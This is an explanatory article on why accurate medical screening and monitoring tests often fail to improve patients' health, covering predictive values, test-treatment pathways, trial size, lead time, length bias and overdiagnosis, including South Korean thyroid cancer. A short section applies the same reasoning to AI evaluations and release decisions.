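# Screening tests that proved accurate but lacked clinical utility

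## What is the difference between an accurate test and a useful one?

A medical test is accurate when its results match the true condition of the people who take it, and useful when those people end up better off than they would have been without it. Accuracy makes usefulness more likely, and most people, including doctors, assume that an accurate test is useful. But in large trials of several tests that detected disease well, or detected it early, researchers found little or no improvement in the health of the people tested. Hospitals and health services often kept using these tests despite the results.

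The difference starts with what a test is for. Citizendium's *Diagnostic test (medical)* distinguishes screening, which looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, from diagnosis, which begins after a patient has noticed that something is wrong. Monitoring repeats a measurement over time to follow a patient's condition or the effect of a treatment. The distinction between screening and diagnosis matters because nearly everyone who attends screening is free of the disease, so the test's mistakes, and any harm that results, fall mostly on healthy people.

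### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Both describe how the test performs in people whose true status is known. A patient with a positive result doesn't know whether she has the condition, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct in the population tested.

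Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, for a condition that 1% of them have. The test flags 90 of the 100 people with the condition and misses 10. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 people without it and wrongly flags the other 495.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Negative result | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
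| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

So 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15%, are correct, and the other 495 people are healthy. The negative results are much more trustworthy, since only 10 in 9,415 are wrong, but 99% of the people tested were healthy to begin with.

The low figure is due as much to the condition's low prevalence as to the test. If the same test were given to 10,000 patients at a clinic where 20% have the condition, it would produce 1,800 true positives and 400 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 82%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, and predictive values as dependent on the population tested. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also shift when the mix of patients changes. A test that served hospital specialists well may therefore produce more false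 positives than true ones when a government offers it to everyone.

Sensitivity alone also proves very little, because a test that flagged every person would have a sensitivity of 100%. The same article describes a real test cutoff with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. At that cutoff, the test caught almost everyone with the condition but also flagged 84% of the people without it.

Mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, does far better than that but still resembles the invented example. *How to create PICO questions about diagnostic tests* (Luijendijk, 2021) gives figures from the first round of the Swedish Two-County trial, a large study of breast screening in women aged 40 to 74. Mammography detected 413 of the 425 women who had cancer, a sensitivity of 97.2%, and its specificity was 95.6%. But only 0.6% of the women had breast cancer, so there were 3,026 false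 positives alongside the 413 correct ones, and the positive predictive value was 12%.

Luijendijk's figures come from an accuracy study, which compares test results with the best available check of each person's true condition, called the reference standard. In the Swedish case, the reference standard for women with a positive mammogram was a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for examination. The researchers did not want to perform biopsies on 65,000 women with normal mammograms, so for them they counted the cancers found through ordinary care over the following year. Such compromises are common and are one reason to treat a sensitivity of 97.2% as an estimate.

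### From validity to utility

A test's clinical validity is how well its result identifies or predicts a condition, and the numbers above all measure it. Its clinical utility is whether using the test, with the care that follows, leaves people better off than not using it. Official definitions do not always separate the two this clearly. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, counts a net improvement in health as clinical utility, but it also counts useful information about a disease. If such information is enough, nearly any accurate test has utility, and the distinction between validity and utility all but disappears. The narrower definition, which requires health to improve, is the one that trials can test.

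An accurate test is useful only if someone acts on the result and the action helps. Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, give the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a disease with no effective treatment.

Accuracy studies end at the test result, so finding out whether a test improves health requires a randomised trial. The trial compares the health of people who were offered the test with the health of people who were not. Chance alone decides who goes into each group, so the groups start out alike except for random differences, even in characteristics nobody measured. Without randomisation, people who choose to have the test may differ from those who decline, and the comparison would partly reflect those existing differences.

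In a screening trial, the relative risk reduction is the fall in risk as a share of the risk without the test. The absolute risk reduction is the same fall in percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that would include the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials.

The Two-County trial can illustrate all of these, because it also tracked deaths. Luijendijk reports that over ten years 0.2% of the women in the screening group died of breast cancer, against 0.3% in the comparison group. These figures are heavily rounded, but taken at face value they give a relative reduction of a third and an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one fewer death per 1,000 women. Both descriptions are correct, but the relative reduction makes the benefit sound larger.

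Luijendijk then counts deaths from every cause, which is reasonable because this captures fatal harms of screening and treatment along with the benefit. On this count the difference disappears, with 7,261 of 77,080 women dying in the screening group and 5,252 of 55,985 in the other, 9.4% in each. Luijendijk concludes that the women did not benefit in terms of their risk of dying, but the data do not justify so strong a conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 percentage points fewer deaths with screening to about 0.4 points more, so the trial could have missed a real reduction of 0.1 points. Breast cancer caused only a small part of all these deaths, and ordinary variation in the rest is enough to hide such an effect. The trial therefore shows that any effect on overall mortality was small, but it cannot rule one out. The same caution applies to most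 screening trials, which is why they usually count deaths from the disease in question, even though that count can miss harm done elsewhere.

A test can detect more disease without improving patients' health. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, discuss a trial of two ways to investigate a suspected blood clot in the leg. One combined ultrasound with a blood test called D-dimer, followed by a further X-ray examination if the two disagreed. The other repeated the ultrasound. The first strategy found 4% more clots, but patients in the two groups fared about equally well. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that did not matter, which would make them a case of overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused trouble.

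They also describe a hypothetical scanner that ignores harmless clots and detects the small ones that will grow dangerous. In an accuracy study that used the standard X-ray of the veins as its reference, every harmless clot the scanner ignored would count as a miss. The scanner would have poor sensitivity, and its makers might well abandon it. A randomised trial could show that it was better than the reference standard, because the trial would measure what happened to patients. Accuracy studies can therefore leave the question of utility open, and can even rank the less useful of two tests higher.

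Accuracy studies are still useful because they are quick and fairly cheap, and they weed out tests that do not deserve a trial. A randomised trial of screening needs many thousands of people and often takes more than ten years, because few participants develop the disease in any one year. Rodger and colleagues also pointed out that regulators did not require such trials before approving a test, although they do for drugs. As a result, published research covers the accuracy of tests more thoroughly than their effects on patients. Gopalakrishna and colleagues examined 47 reviews of test accuracy from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, and found that only nine explained what a false positive would mean for the patient and only eight did so for a false negative.

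### Six tests

Four of the tests whose histories bear on this question are screening tests:

- Urine tests in infants look for substances released by neuroblastoma, a childhood tumour of nerve tissue.
- Chest X-rays, and later low-dose CT scans, look for lung cancer in people who smoke or used to smoke.
- Screening for ovarian cancer relies on ultrasound and on a blood test for a protein called CA-125.
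- The PSA test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein made by the prostate, as a possible sign of prostate cancer.

The other two are forms of monitoring:

- Continuous fetal heart monitoring records a baby's heart rate throughout labour, so that staff can step in if the baby seems short of oxygen.
- The pulmonary artery catheter, a thin tube that doctors thread through the heart into the artery leading to the lungs, measures pressures and blood flow in critically ill patients.

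The description "accurate but useless" fits the six tests unevenly. Some were less accurate than their advocates had hoped, which explains part of their failure. PSA screening does prevent some deaths, but whether that benefit outweighs the harm is disputed. The catheter gives a pressure reading rather than a yes or a no, so sensitivity and specificity do not apply to it in any simple way, and its accuracy depends on whether the reading is right.

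### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers and governments often use these tests to judge a model's risks, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Many of the tests measure the danger indirectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot observe whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may instead check whether the model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

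The medical distinction also applies to AI evaluations, because their results are supposed to guide a decision too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations in highly consequential decisions about releasing models, although test results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to establish which decision depends on a test before they build it. They warn that a test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to a reckless release, and that one that is too strict may hold back a harmless model.

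Some writers compare AI evaluation with medicine directly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) borrows the principle that a trial supports claims only in proportion to its statistical power, its ability to detect an effect of a given size. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 test prompts with no harmful answer is good evidence about harms that would appear around once in a hundred prompts, but weak evidence about harms that would appear once in a thousand. This concerns validity, or what one may infer from a clean result. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) comes closer to utility by proposing to compare how people perform alone, how the AI performs alone and how the two perform together, so that the AI does not get credit for gains that came from its users. The comparison would measure what an AI system adds to someone's work, but not whether an evaluation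 adds anything to its readers' decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice as limited.

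## What must happen between a correct result and a better outcome?

In *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (2012), Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues divide the route from a test to a patient's health into five steps that make up the test-treatment pathway. Someone carries out the test, a doctor considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, and chooses a treatment, and the patient receives it. The treatment then has to work. They based the pathway on a large set of trials that randomised patients to different tests and followed them through treatment, and they found examples in those trials of problems throughout the pathway.

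### Where the pathway breaks

Sometimes a test gives no clear result. In a trial of patients with acute chest pain, some had an exercise electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion, and others had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors sent more of the exercise group for angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, because the exercise test was more often inconclusive. Some of those patients could not safely take it. Rodger and colleagues note that accuracy studies often don't report how many tests were inconclusive or impossible, so a test can seem to perform better in those studies than it does in a clinic.

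Doctors may also decline to act on a clear result. Researchers added a rapid genetic test (PCR) to the usual analysis of swabs from patients with lower airway infections, hoping to distinguish viral from bacterial infections sooner. Treatment did not start any earlier, because the physicians did not want to act on the PCR result alone and waited for the slower bacterial results.

The best-documented failure is in the choice of treatment. Positron emission tomography (PET) can show that a lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest, where surgery will not cure it. In one trial, PET identified such patients, but as many people had their chests opened in the PET group as in the comparison group. The surgeons still preferred to confirm the scan's findings by operating. The researchers had recorded each decision, so they could trace the result to a strong preference for operating on all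 patients with stage IIIa cancer.

Other surgeons did act on PET. *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2017) includes a Dutch-led trial in which 19 of 92 patients had a futile chest operation after PET, compared with 39 of 96 without it. The two trials may have differed in their patients as well as their surgeons. But the same kind of scan halved futile operations in one trial and made no difference to operations in the other, so sensitivity and specificity could not have predicted its utility.

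After the doctor chooses a treatment, the patient has to accept it and keep to it. The evidence that this step fails is weaker. In a trial of hysteroscopy, an examination of the womb with a small camera, women who watched the procedure on a screen were more anxious and less optimistic about the treatment they were offered, although they coped better with the discomfort. Such pessimism might lead some patients to abandon treatment, but Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues do not report that it did.

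Finally, the treatment may not help the extra cases, as probably happened with the small calf clots in the trial of ultrasound and D-dimer. In a bladder cancer trial, by contrast, doctors using fluorescent light found more early tumours than doctors using white light, treated them at once, and significantly reduced the recurrence rate.

### Effects that do not depend on accuracy

A test can also help or harm people without changing anyone's diagnosis. Surgeons can check whether breast cancer has spread by removing one or a few "sentinel" lymph nodes from the armpit instead of many. Patients who have the smaller operation suffer much less swelling and numbness in the arm, whatever the test result.

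A test can also improve outcomes by giving doctors results sooner. Patients who caught pneumonia while on a ventilator had fewer days of fever and fewer days on the machine when doctors used a rapid test to learn which antibiotics would work, an average of 2.8 days sooner. *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing* (Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, 2015) describes a trial of bedside ultrasound for injured patients in emergency departments. Patients who needed surgery reached it after an average of 57 minutes with the ultrasound, compared with 166 minutes without it. The ultrasound group also had fewer serious complications.

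Doctors' confidence also matters, particularly in surgery. Surgeons planning operations on narrowed leg arteries got clearer pictures from one type of X-ray imaging than from CT scans, on which calcium deposits obscured the vessels. They also trusted their plans more with the clearer pictures, but that does not show whether patients benefited.

A test can affect patients' health by changing what they believe, and this effect is the hardest to predict. People with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than those who only saw a doctor, perhaps because the image showed a harmless abnormality that gave them a reason to feel ill. But *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which back-pain patients did slightly better after imaging, apparently because it reassured them. The direction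 of the effect seems to depend on what patients learn and how someone explains it.

### Calculating the net benefit

The part of the pathway that does run through accuracy can be put in a formula. Suppose that doctors treat everyone who tests positive and nobody who tests negative. Compared with treating nobody, the expected net benefit for each person tested is:

p·Se·B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)·H − T

Here p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. B is the average benefit of treating a true case, H is the harm of treating a healthy person, and T is the harm of the test. B, H and T must be in the same unit, such as days of healthy life. The formula leaves out missed cases because they would have gone untreated without the test. If a false negative result makes people ignore later symptoms, the formula needs another term for that harm.

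Suppose the invented test, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, is again given to 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition. Suppose also that treatment gives each person with the condition 300 more days of healthy life and takes 20 days from each healthy person, while the test takes half a day from everyone. The 90 true positives gain 27,000 days in total, the 495 false positives lose 9,900, and testing takes 5,000. The net gain is 12,100 days, or 1.21 days per person tested.

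| Net benefit per person tested | Treatment gives a true case 300 days | Treatment gives a true case nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | +1.21 days | −1.49 days |
| Perfect accuracy | +2.50 days | −0.50 days |

If treatment gives true cases no benefit (B = 0), even a perfect test leaves people worse off by the harm of taking it. Better accuracy reduces the damage because fewer healthy people receive treatment, but it cannot produce a gain. For the imperfect test to break even, treatment must give each true case at least 166 days.

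B is an average over all the true cases the test finds, so overdiagnosis lowers B while sensitivity stays high. If treatment has side effects, an overdiagnosed patient adds a negative value to that average.

The formula also assumes that doctors follow the result, and sometimes they have good reason not to. Suppose half the patients tested have the condition, and the test, benefits and harms are the same as before. Treating everyone without testing gains 140 days per patient, while testing and treating only the positives gains 134. Treating everyone does better because 9.5% of patients with a negative result still have the condition, and treatment gains 300 days for a patient who has it but loses only 20 for one who doesn't. A sensible doctor would therefore treat everyone whatever the result, so the test has no value for the decision and leaves patients half a day worse off. Likewise, an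 AI evaluation would have no value for a release decision if the developer were going to release the model whatever the score.

PET could do little for the stage IIIa patients in the lung cancer trial unless the surgeons were wrong to believe that such patients benefit from an operation, in which case the surgeons failed to use valuable information from the scan. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues blame a badly conceived treatment strategy rather than the scan, but the trial cannot show who would have done better without an operation, because nearly everyone had one.

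When a new test replaces an old one, its benefit is measured against the old test rather than against treating nobody. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for this comparison. The formula multiplies the probability of each change in a patient's classification, such as from a missed case to a detected one or from a false alarm to a correct all-clear, by the gain or loss that follows. The sum of these products is the expected difference between the tests. Patients who would get the same result from both tests, usually the great majority, add nothing to it.

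### What the trials found

Siontis and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes*, collected 140 randomised trials of diagnostic tests, which contained 153 comparisons. Patient outcomes improved by a statistically significant amount in 28 of the comparisons (18%). The researchers found no link between the effect on patients and two earlier steps in the pathway, accuracy and changes in care. They concluded that neither accuracy nor an effect on doctors' decisions necessarily indicates a benefit to patients.

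The finding about accuracy rests on only about ten trials, judging from its correlation of −0.24 and P value of 0.51. With so few trials, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The correlation with the use of treatment, 0.18, came from many more comparisons and fell just short of significance, so a weak link is quite possible.

El Dib and colleagues randomly sampled records from MEDLINE, the main database of medical research, and found 103 eligible trials. Of the 41 that reported deaths, only the Dutch-led PET trial found a significant difference. The risk of death with PET was about a third of the risk without it, a surprisingly large effect for a scan. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce about two significant results in 41 trials, so this one deserves little weight.

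Significant differences were more common for illness and complications, appearing in 11 of 63 trials. But six of those 11 results concerned operations, other procedures or discharge from hospital, which are changes in care more than in health. Avoiding a pointless chest operation benefits a patient, but discharging more people from hospital is a benefit only if they stay well. El Dib and colleagues also excluded trials of screening and monitoring, so their figures do not apply directly to neuroblastoma screening or the pulmonary artery catheter, for example.

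Such trials are often of poor quality. In *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017) examined a different set of 103 trials and judged 101 to be at risk of bias. Only five trials kept patients from knowing which test had guided their care, and only four kept doctors from knowing. This is a serious weakness where patients' beliefs affect how much pain they report.

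### How large a trial has to be

In a letter replying to Siontis and colleagues, Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks objected that counting treatments cannot show whether the right patients received them. They added that some tests, like the emergency ultrasound, help because they are fast, so there was no reason to expect a correlation with accuracy. They also argued that many of the trials were too small to detect a benefit.

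In their example, 20% of participants have the disease, and the new test's sensitivity is 20 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the tests agree about everyone else, the new one changes the result for 20% of that 20%, or 4% of participants. The other 96% receive the same care in both arms of the trial, which dilutes the effect. If treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points among the 4%, it lowers the risk across the trial by only 0.8 points.

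The letter gives the necessary increase in sample size as 25 times (1 divided by 4%), which is too low for an ordinary trial. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so an effect one twenty-fifth as large requires 25 × 25, or 625, times as many. This figure assumes that outcomes vary as much across the whole trial as they do among the 4%. They often vary less, because healthy participants rarely suffer the outcome, and this makes the multiplier smaller.

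A worked case gives a sense of the range. Let treatment reduce the risk of a bad outcome in people with the disease from 40% to 20%, let healthy people face no risk, and let the two tests have sensitivities of 60% and 80%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need these numbers:

| Design | Patients tested | Patients randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment against no treatment, in people known to have the disease | none | 164 |
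| Old test against new test, everyone randomised | about 24,200 | about 24,200 |
| Both tests for everyone, only those with conflicting results randomised | 4,100 | 164 |

In the second design, 5.6% of patients would have a bad outcome with the old test and 4.8% with the new one. Detecting that difference takes about 150 times as many patients as the treatment trial. In an ordinary trial, that multiplier approaches 25 only if the outcome is rare and almost nobody outside the 4% of patients can have it.

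The figure of 25 does fit the last design in the table. In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) calculate how many patients to test by dividing the number of conflicting results that a trial needs by the share of patients who have them. In their example, a comparison of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, researchers would have to test 9,286 women to find 780 with conflicting results. The design greatly reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but Hot and colleagues and Rodger and colleagues both point out that doctors know the patient's two tests disagree and may treat her differently because of it.

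Real trials are much smaller than this. The 49 trials of diagnostic tests that Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks counted in the collection of Siontis and colleagues had a median of 372 patients. In the worked case, a trial of that size would include about 15 people whose result depended on which test they had. El Dib and colleagues calculated that only two of the 40 trials without a significant effect on deaths were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction in risk. Most of the negative results in these surveys therefore don't settle whether the tests improved outcomes.

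The objection is sound, but it does not show that the tests worked. The diluted effect is real, because it is what a health service would get by switching tests. If the new test reduces bad outcomes by 0.8 percentage points, 125 people must have it to spare one of them a bad outcome. That may be worthwhile for a cheap, harmless blood test but not for a risky procedure.

### When accuracy data are enough

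Some new tests do not need a trial of their own. Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in 2006, as Bossuyt reports, that accuracy studies suffice when a new test is safer or more specific than the old one and about equally sensitive. If both tests find the same cases, earlier trials have already measured the effect of treating them, and the only change is that fewer people are harmed by the procedure or by false alarms. Equal sensitivity does not guarantee that the tests find the same cases, because each can miss different people.

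Results from earlier treatment trials may not apply to the extra cases that a more sensitive test finds, because nobody in those trials had a case that only the new test can detect. Staub and colleagues say the old results can be applied if the extra patients face a high enough risk from the disease to make treatment worthwhile and the treatment's relative effect is similar in mild and severe disease. The benefit to true cases must also outweigh the harm to the additional people with false positive results.

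These conditions can be hard to meet, as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast shows. In women already diagnosed with breast cancer, MRI finds further small tumours that other imaging misses, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. Staub and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether the larger operations improve women's health. They recommend a randomised trial where such doubt remains. The trial can be limited to the patients in question, which avoids most of the dilution.

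If a full trial isn't feasible, researchers can use the linked-evidence approach, which estimates each step separately and combines the estimates in a model. The net-benefit formula is about the simplest example. Accuracy studies supply Se and Sp, treatment trials supply B and H, and studies of doctors' decisions show how often a result changes what doctors do. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks prefer such models to most new trials because an adequate trial often costs too much and takes too long. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* adds that the technology has often changed by the time a trial ends. El Dib and colleagues, by contrast, want more trials with better funding, because 12 trials in their sample found a significant difference.

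Official bodies also disagree about how to assess a test when no trial has followed patients from test to outcome. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, compared seven agencies with detailed guidance on assessing tests. All seven regard accuracy alone as insufficient and prefer such trials. When these are missing, four agencies, in the United States, Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, link evidence from separate studies, while the German agency may commission new research. The review found no guidance on what to do when a trial and a linked model disagree.

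A model can replace a trial when good evidence, from the kind of patients who will have the test, supports every link between result and outcome. In the lung cancer trials, a model that assumed surgeons would follow the scan would have been roughly right for one group of hospitals and wrong for the other, and only a study of what the surgeons did could have shown which. Models also omit effects their builders did not think of, such as an X-ray making a sore back feel worse.

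In screening, the weakest link is usually the evidence that treatment helps people whose disease was found by the test. Treatment trials mostly enrol patients who saw a doctor because of symptoms, so they cannot show how the same treatment affects a cancer that screening finds years earlier, or one that is overdiagnosed.

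## How can screening lengthen survival without preventing deaths?

One way to judge a screening test is to compare the patients whose cancer it found with patients who went to a doctor because of symptoms. The usual measure is five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. It tends to be higher, often much higher, for patients with screen-detected cancer. But lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis would make it higher even if early treatment did nothing for them.

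### Lead time

Lead time is the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a group of patients who are diagnosed with cancer at 67, because of symptoms, and all die at 70. None of them lives five years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%. Nobody has lived any longer, and the patients have spent seven more years knowing that they have cancer.

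Screening can only work by finding disease earlier, so even a test that saves lives adds lead time. Survival measured from diagnosis therefore rises whether or not the test prevents deaths.

### Length bias

Length bias is the tendency of periodic screening to find slow-growing disease more often than fast-growing disease. Screening can find a tumour between the time it becomes large enough to detect and the time it causes symptoms. Suppose a town has 100 new cases a year of a slow tumour, which is detectable for eight years before it causes symptoms, and 100 of a fast one, which is detectable for one year. On any given day, 800 residents have a detectable slow tumour and 100 have a detectable fast one. A single round of screening with a perfect test would find eight slow tumours for every fast one, while doctors who wait for symptoms would see equal numbers.

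Suppose also that 90% of patients with the slow tumour and 10% of those with the fast one survive five years, and that early diagnosis changes neither figure, so lead time has no effect. Five-year survival is then 50% among patients diagnosed from symptoms and 81% among those diagnosed by screening.

Repeating the screen reduces the imbalance. A screen every two years would eventually find all the slow tumours but only half of the fast ones, since the other half would become detectable and cause symptoms between screens. Patients with these missed tumours would join the symptomatic group and make its survival look worse.

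### Overdiagnosis

Detecting cancers that would never have harmed anyone can distort survival rates the most. In another example from Wegwarth and colleagues, doctors diagnose cancer in 1,000 people from their symptoms, and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then adds 2,000 people with cancers that do not progress, all of whom survive. The five-year survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000 patients), although the same 600 people have died.

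In an overdiagnosed patient, the screening test correctly detects cancer and a biopsy confirms it, so an accuracy study would count the case as a true positive. After a false positive, by contrast, further tests usually show that the person does not have cancer.

*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (2026) defines a patient as overdiagnosed if the lead time is longer than the patient has left to live. Even a growing tumour is therefore overdiagnosed if the patient would have died of something else before noticing it. Overdiagnosis depends on the patient's general health as well as on the tumour, and it becomes more likely with age. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, describe a broader use of the word, which includes labelling people who have mild symptoms or a very low risk of illness.

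Doctors cannot tell which of their patients are overdiagnosed. To find out, they would have to leave a cancer untreated until the patient died of another cause without ever having symptoms. Most patients have treatment, and if they stay well afterwards, either the treatment cured them or they were never in danger. Moynihan and colleagues point out that these good results strengthen belief in the treatment, which encourages doctors to treat more harmless disease.

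### Estimating overdiagnosis

Researchers can estimate how many people are overdiagnosed, although nobody can identify them individually. *Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates* describes the ideal study, a randomised trial in which the control group is never screened and researchers follow both groups until everyone has died. At first the screened group has more diagnoses, because screening brings them forward. After screening stops, it has fewer new diagnoses than the control group, which catches up. Any excess diagnoses that remain in the screened group at the end are overdiagnosis.

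Suppose that two groups of women each have 30 cancers a year that will cause symptoms. One group has screening for ten years, which brings every diagnosis forward by three years and also finds 15 harmless cancers. Ignoring deaths and ageing, the total numbers of diagnoses are:

| | Screened | Not screened | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years, when screening stops | 405 | 300 | 35% |
| After 13 years | 405 | 390 | 3.8% |
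| After 30 years | 915 | 900 | 1.7% |

Short follow-up inflates the estimate. Counting for only ten years would give 105 extra cases, but 90 of those are cancers that would have caused symptoms within the next three years.

In practice lead times vary, and a few are very long. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, simulated twenty years of breast screening with no overdiagnosis. They assumed an exponential distribution of lead times with an average of 40 months, so 22% exceeded five years and 5% exceeded ten. Lead time alone produced a large excess of cases, which only long follow-up could remove.

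Real programmes show the same difficulty. *Balancing harms and benefits of service mammography screening programs* recommends waiting at least five years after screening ends before estimating overdiagnosis. It followed women for a median of 15.4 years but could estimate overdiagnosis only for those aged 60 to 69 at the start, because the younger women were still being invited or had stopped too recently. Five years may not be enough. *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program* used nationwide data and found that women who had left the programme still had fewer new cancers than expected ten years later, so the catching up had not finished.

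Researchers who cannot wait have to correct for lead time with a model, and the result depends heavily on the model. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* reports an excess of 36.2% in an Italian programme before the correction and 4.6% after it. An earlier study by Jonsson and colleagues found that the correction hardly changed the excess. The correction can also remove some of the real overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosed cancers would never have caused symptoms, so including them when estimating the average lead time makes the estimate too long.

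Published estimates vary for other reasons too. When a study has no control group, researchers must guess how many cancers would have appeared without screening, usually by extending earlier trends. Some estimates include very early growths that have not invaded the surrounding tissue; leaving them out reduced the Italian estimate to 3.2%. If a trial offers screening to its control group at the end, that group also acquires overdiagnosed cases, which makes the estimate too low. Estimates also depend on the denominator. The 15 harmless cancers in the example are 5% of the 300 cancers expected during the screening years but 1.7% of those expected over thirty years.

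### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national screening programme did not include the thyroid, but many healthy people had cheap ultrasound examinations of it at clinics. According to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, the rate of new thyroid cancers rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. Deaths from the disease changed very little.

In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients to find out what kind of cancers these were. Tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008, and the median size at diagnosis fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. The share of patients whose cancer was found by screening rose from 15% to 56%. Cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased.

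A real rise in the disease could explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it, given the pattern by income. In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, people with high incomes had more screening and more thyroid cancer, while people with low incomes had a higher death rate from it. For lung cancer and stroke, the comparison diseases, people with high incomes had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

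National registry figures in Park, Jung and colleagues' *Cancer Statistics in Korea* show how small any benefit from thyroid cancer screening could have been. Between 1999 and 2022, the age-standardised rate of new cases rose from 6.5 to 48.4 per 100,000, while the death rate fell from 0.4 to 0.3. Even if screening had prevented every death expected at the 1999 rate, there would have been about 100 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. Five-year relative survival, which compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, rose from 94.5% in the mid-1990s to 100.1%, meaning that patients as a group were no more likely to die within five years than their peers.

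Thyroid surgery harmed some patients. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation. Of these, 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients who have the operation must also take thyroid hormone for life.

Thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea fell sharply after 2012, and some researchers now worry that doctors are missing dangerous cancers. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.76 deaths from thyroid cancer per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. But this rate includes only diagnosed patients, so it rises when fewer people with harmless cancers are diagnosed, even if the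 number of deaths stays the same.

That effect cannot account for the whole increase. New diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak, which could at most nearly double the death rate among patients, but the rate more than tripled. Short follow-up probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers followed the 2018 patients for two years at most, and the most aggressive cancers kill early. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling. Doctors may have missed some dangerous cancers, but these figures are not enough to establish that they did.

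Jung and Jung (2026), in *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*, describe a renewed rise in diagnoses in recent years, after the earlier fall. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* reports 35,440 new cases in 2023, compared with 3,407 in 1999.

### Why trials count deaths instead

Survival is calculated only among people with a diagnosis, and screening changes who is diagnosed and when. Screening trials avoid this problem by measuring disease-specific mortality, which is the number of deaths from the disease divided by the total number of people in each group, whether the group was offered screening or not. They count deaths from the day each person was randomised.

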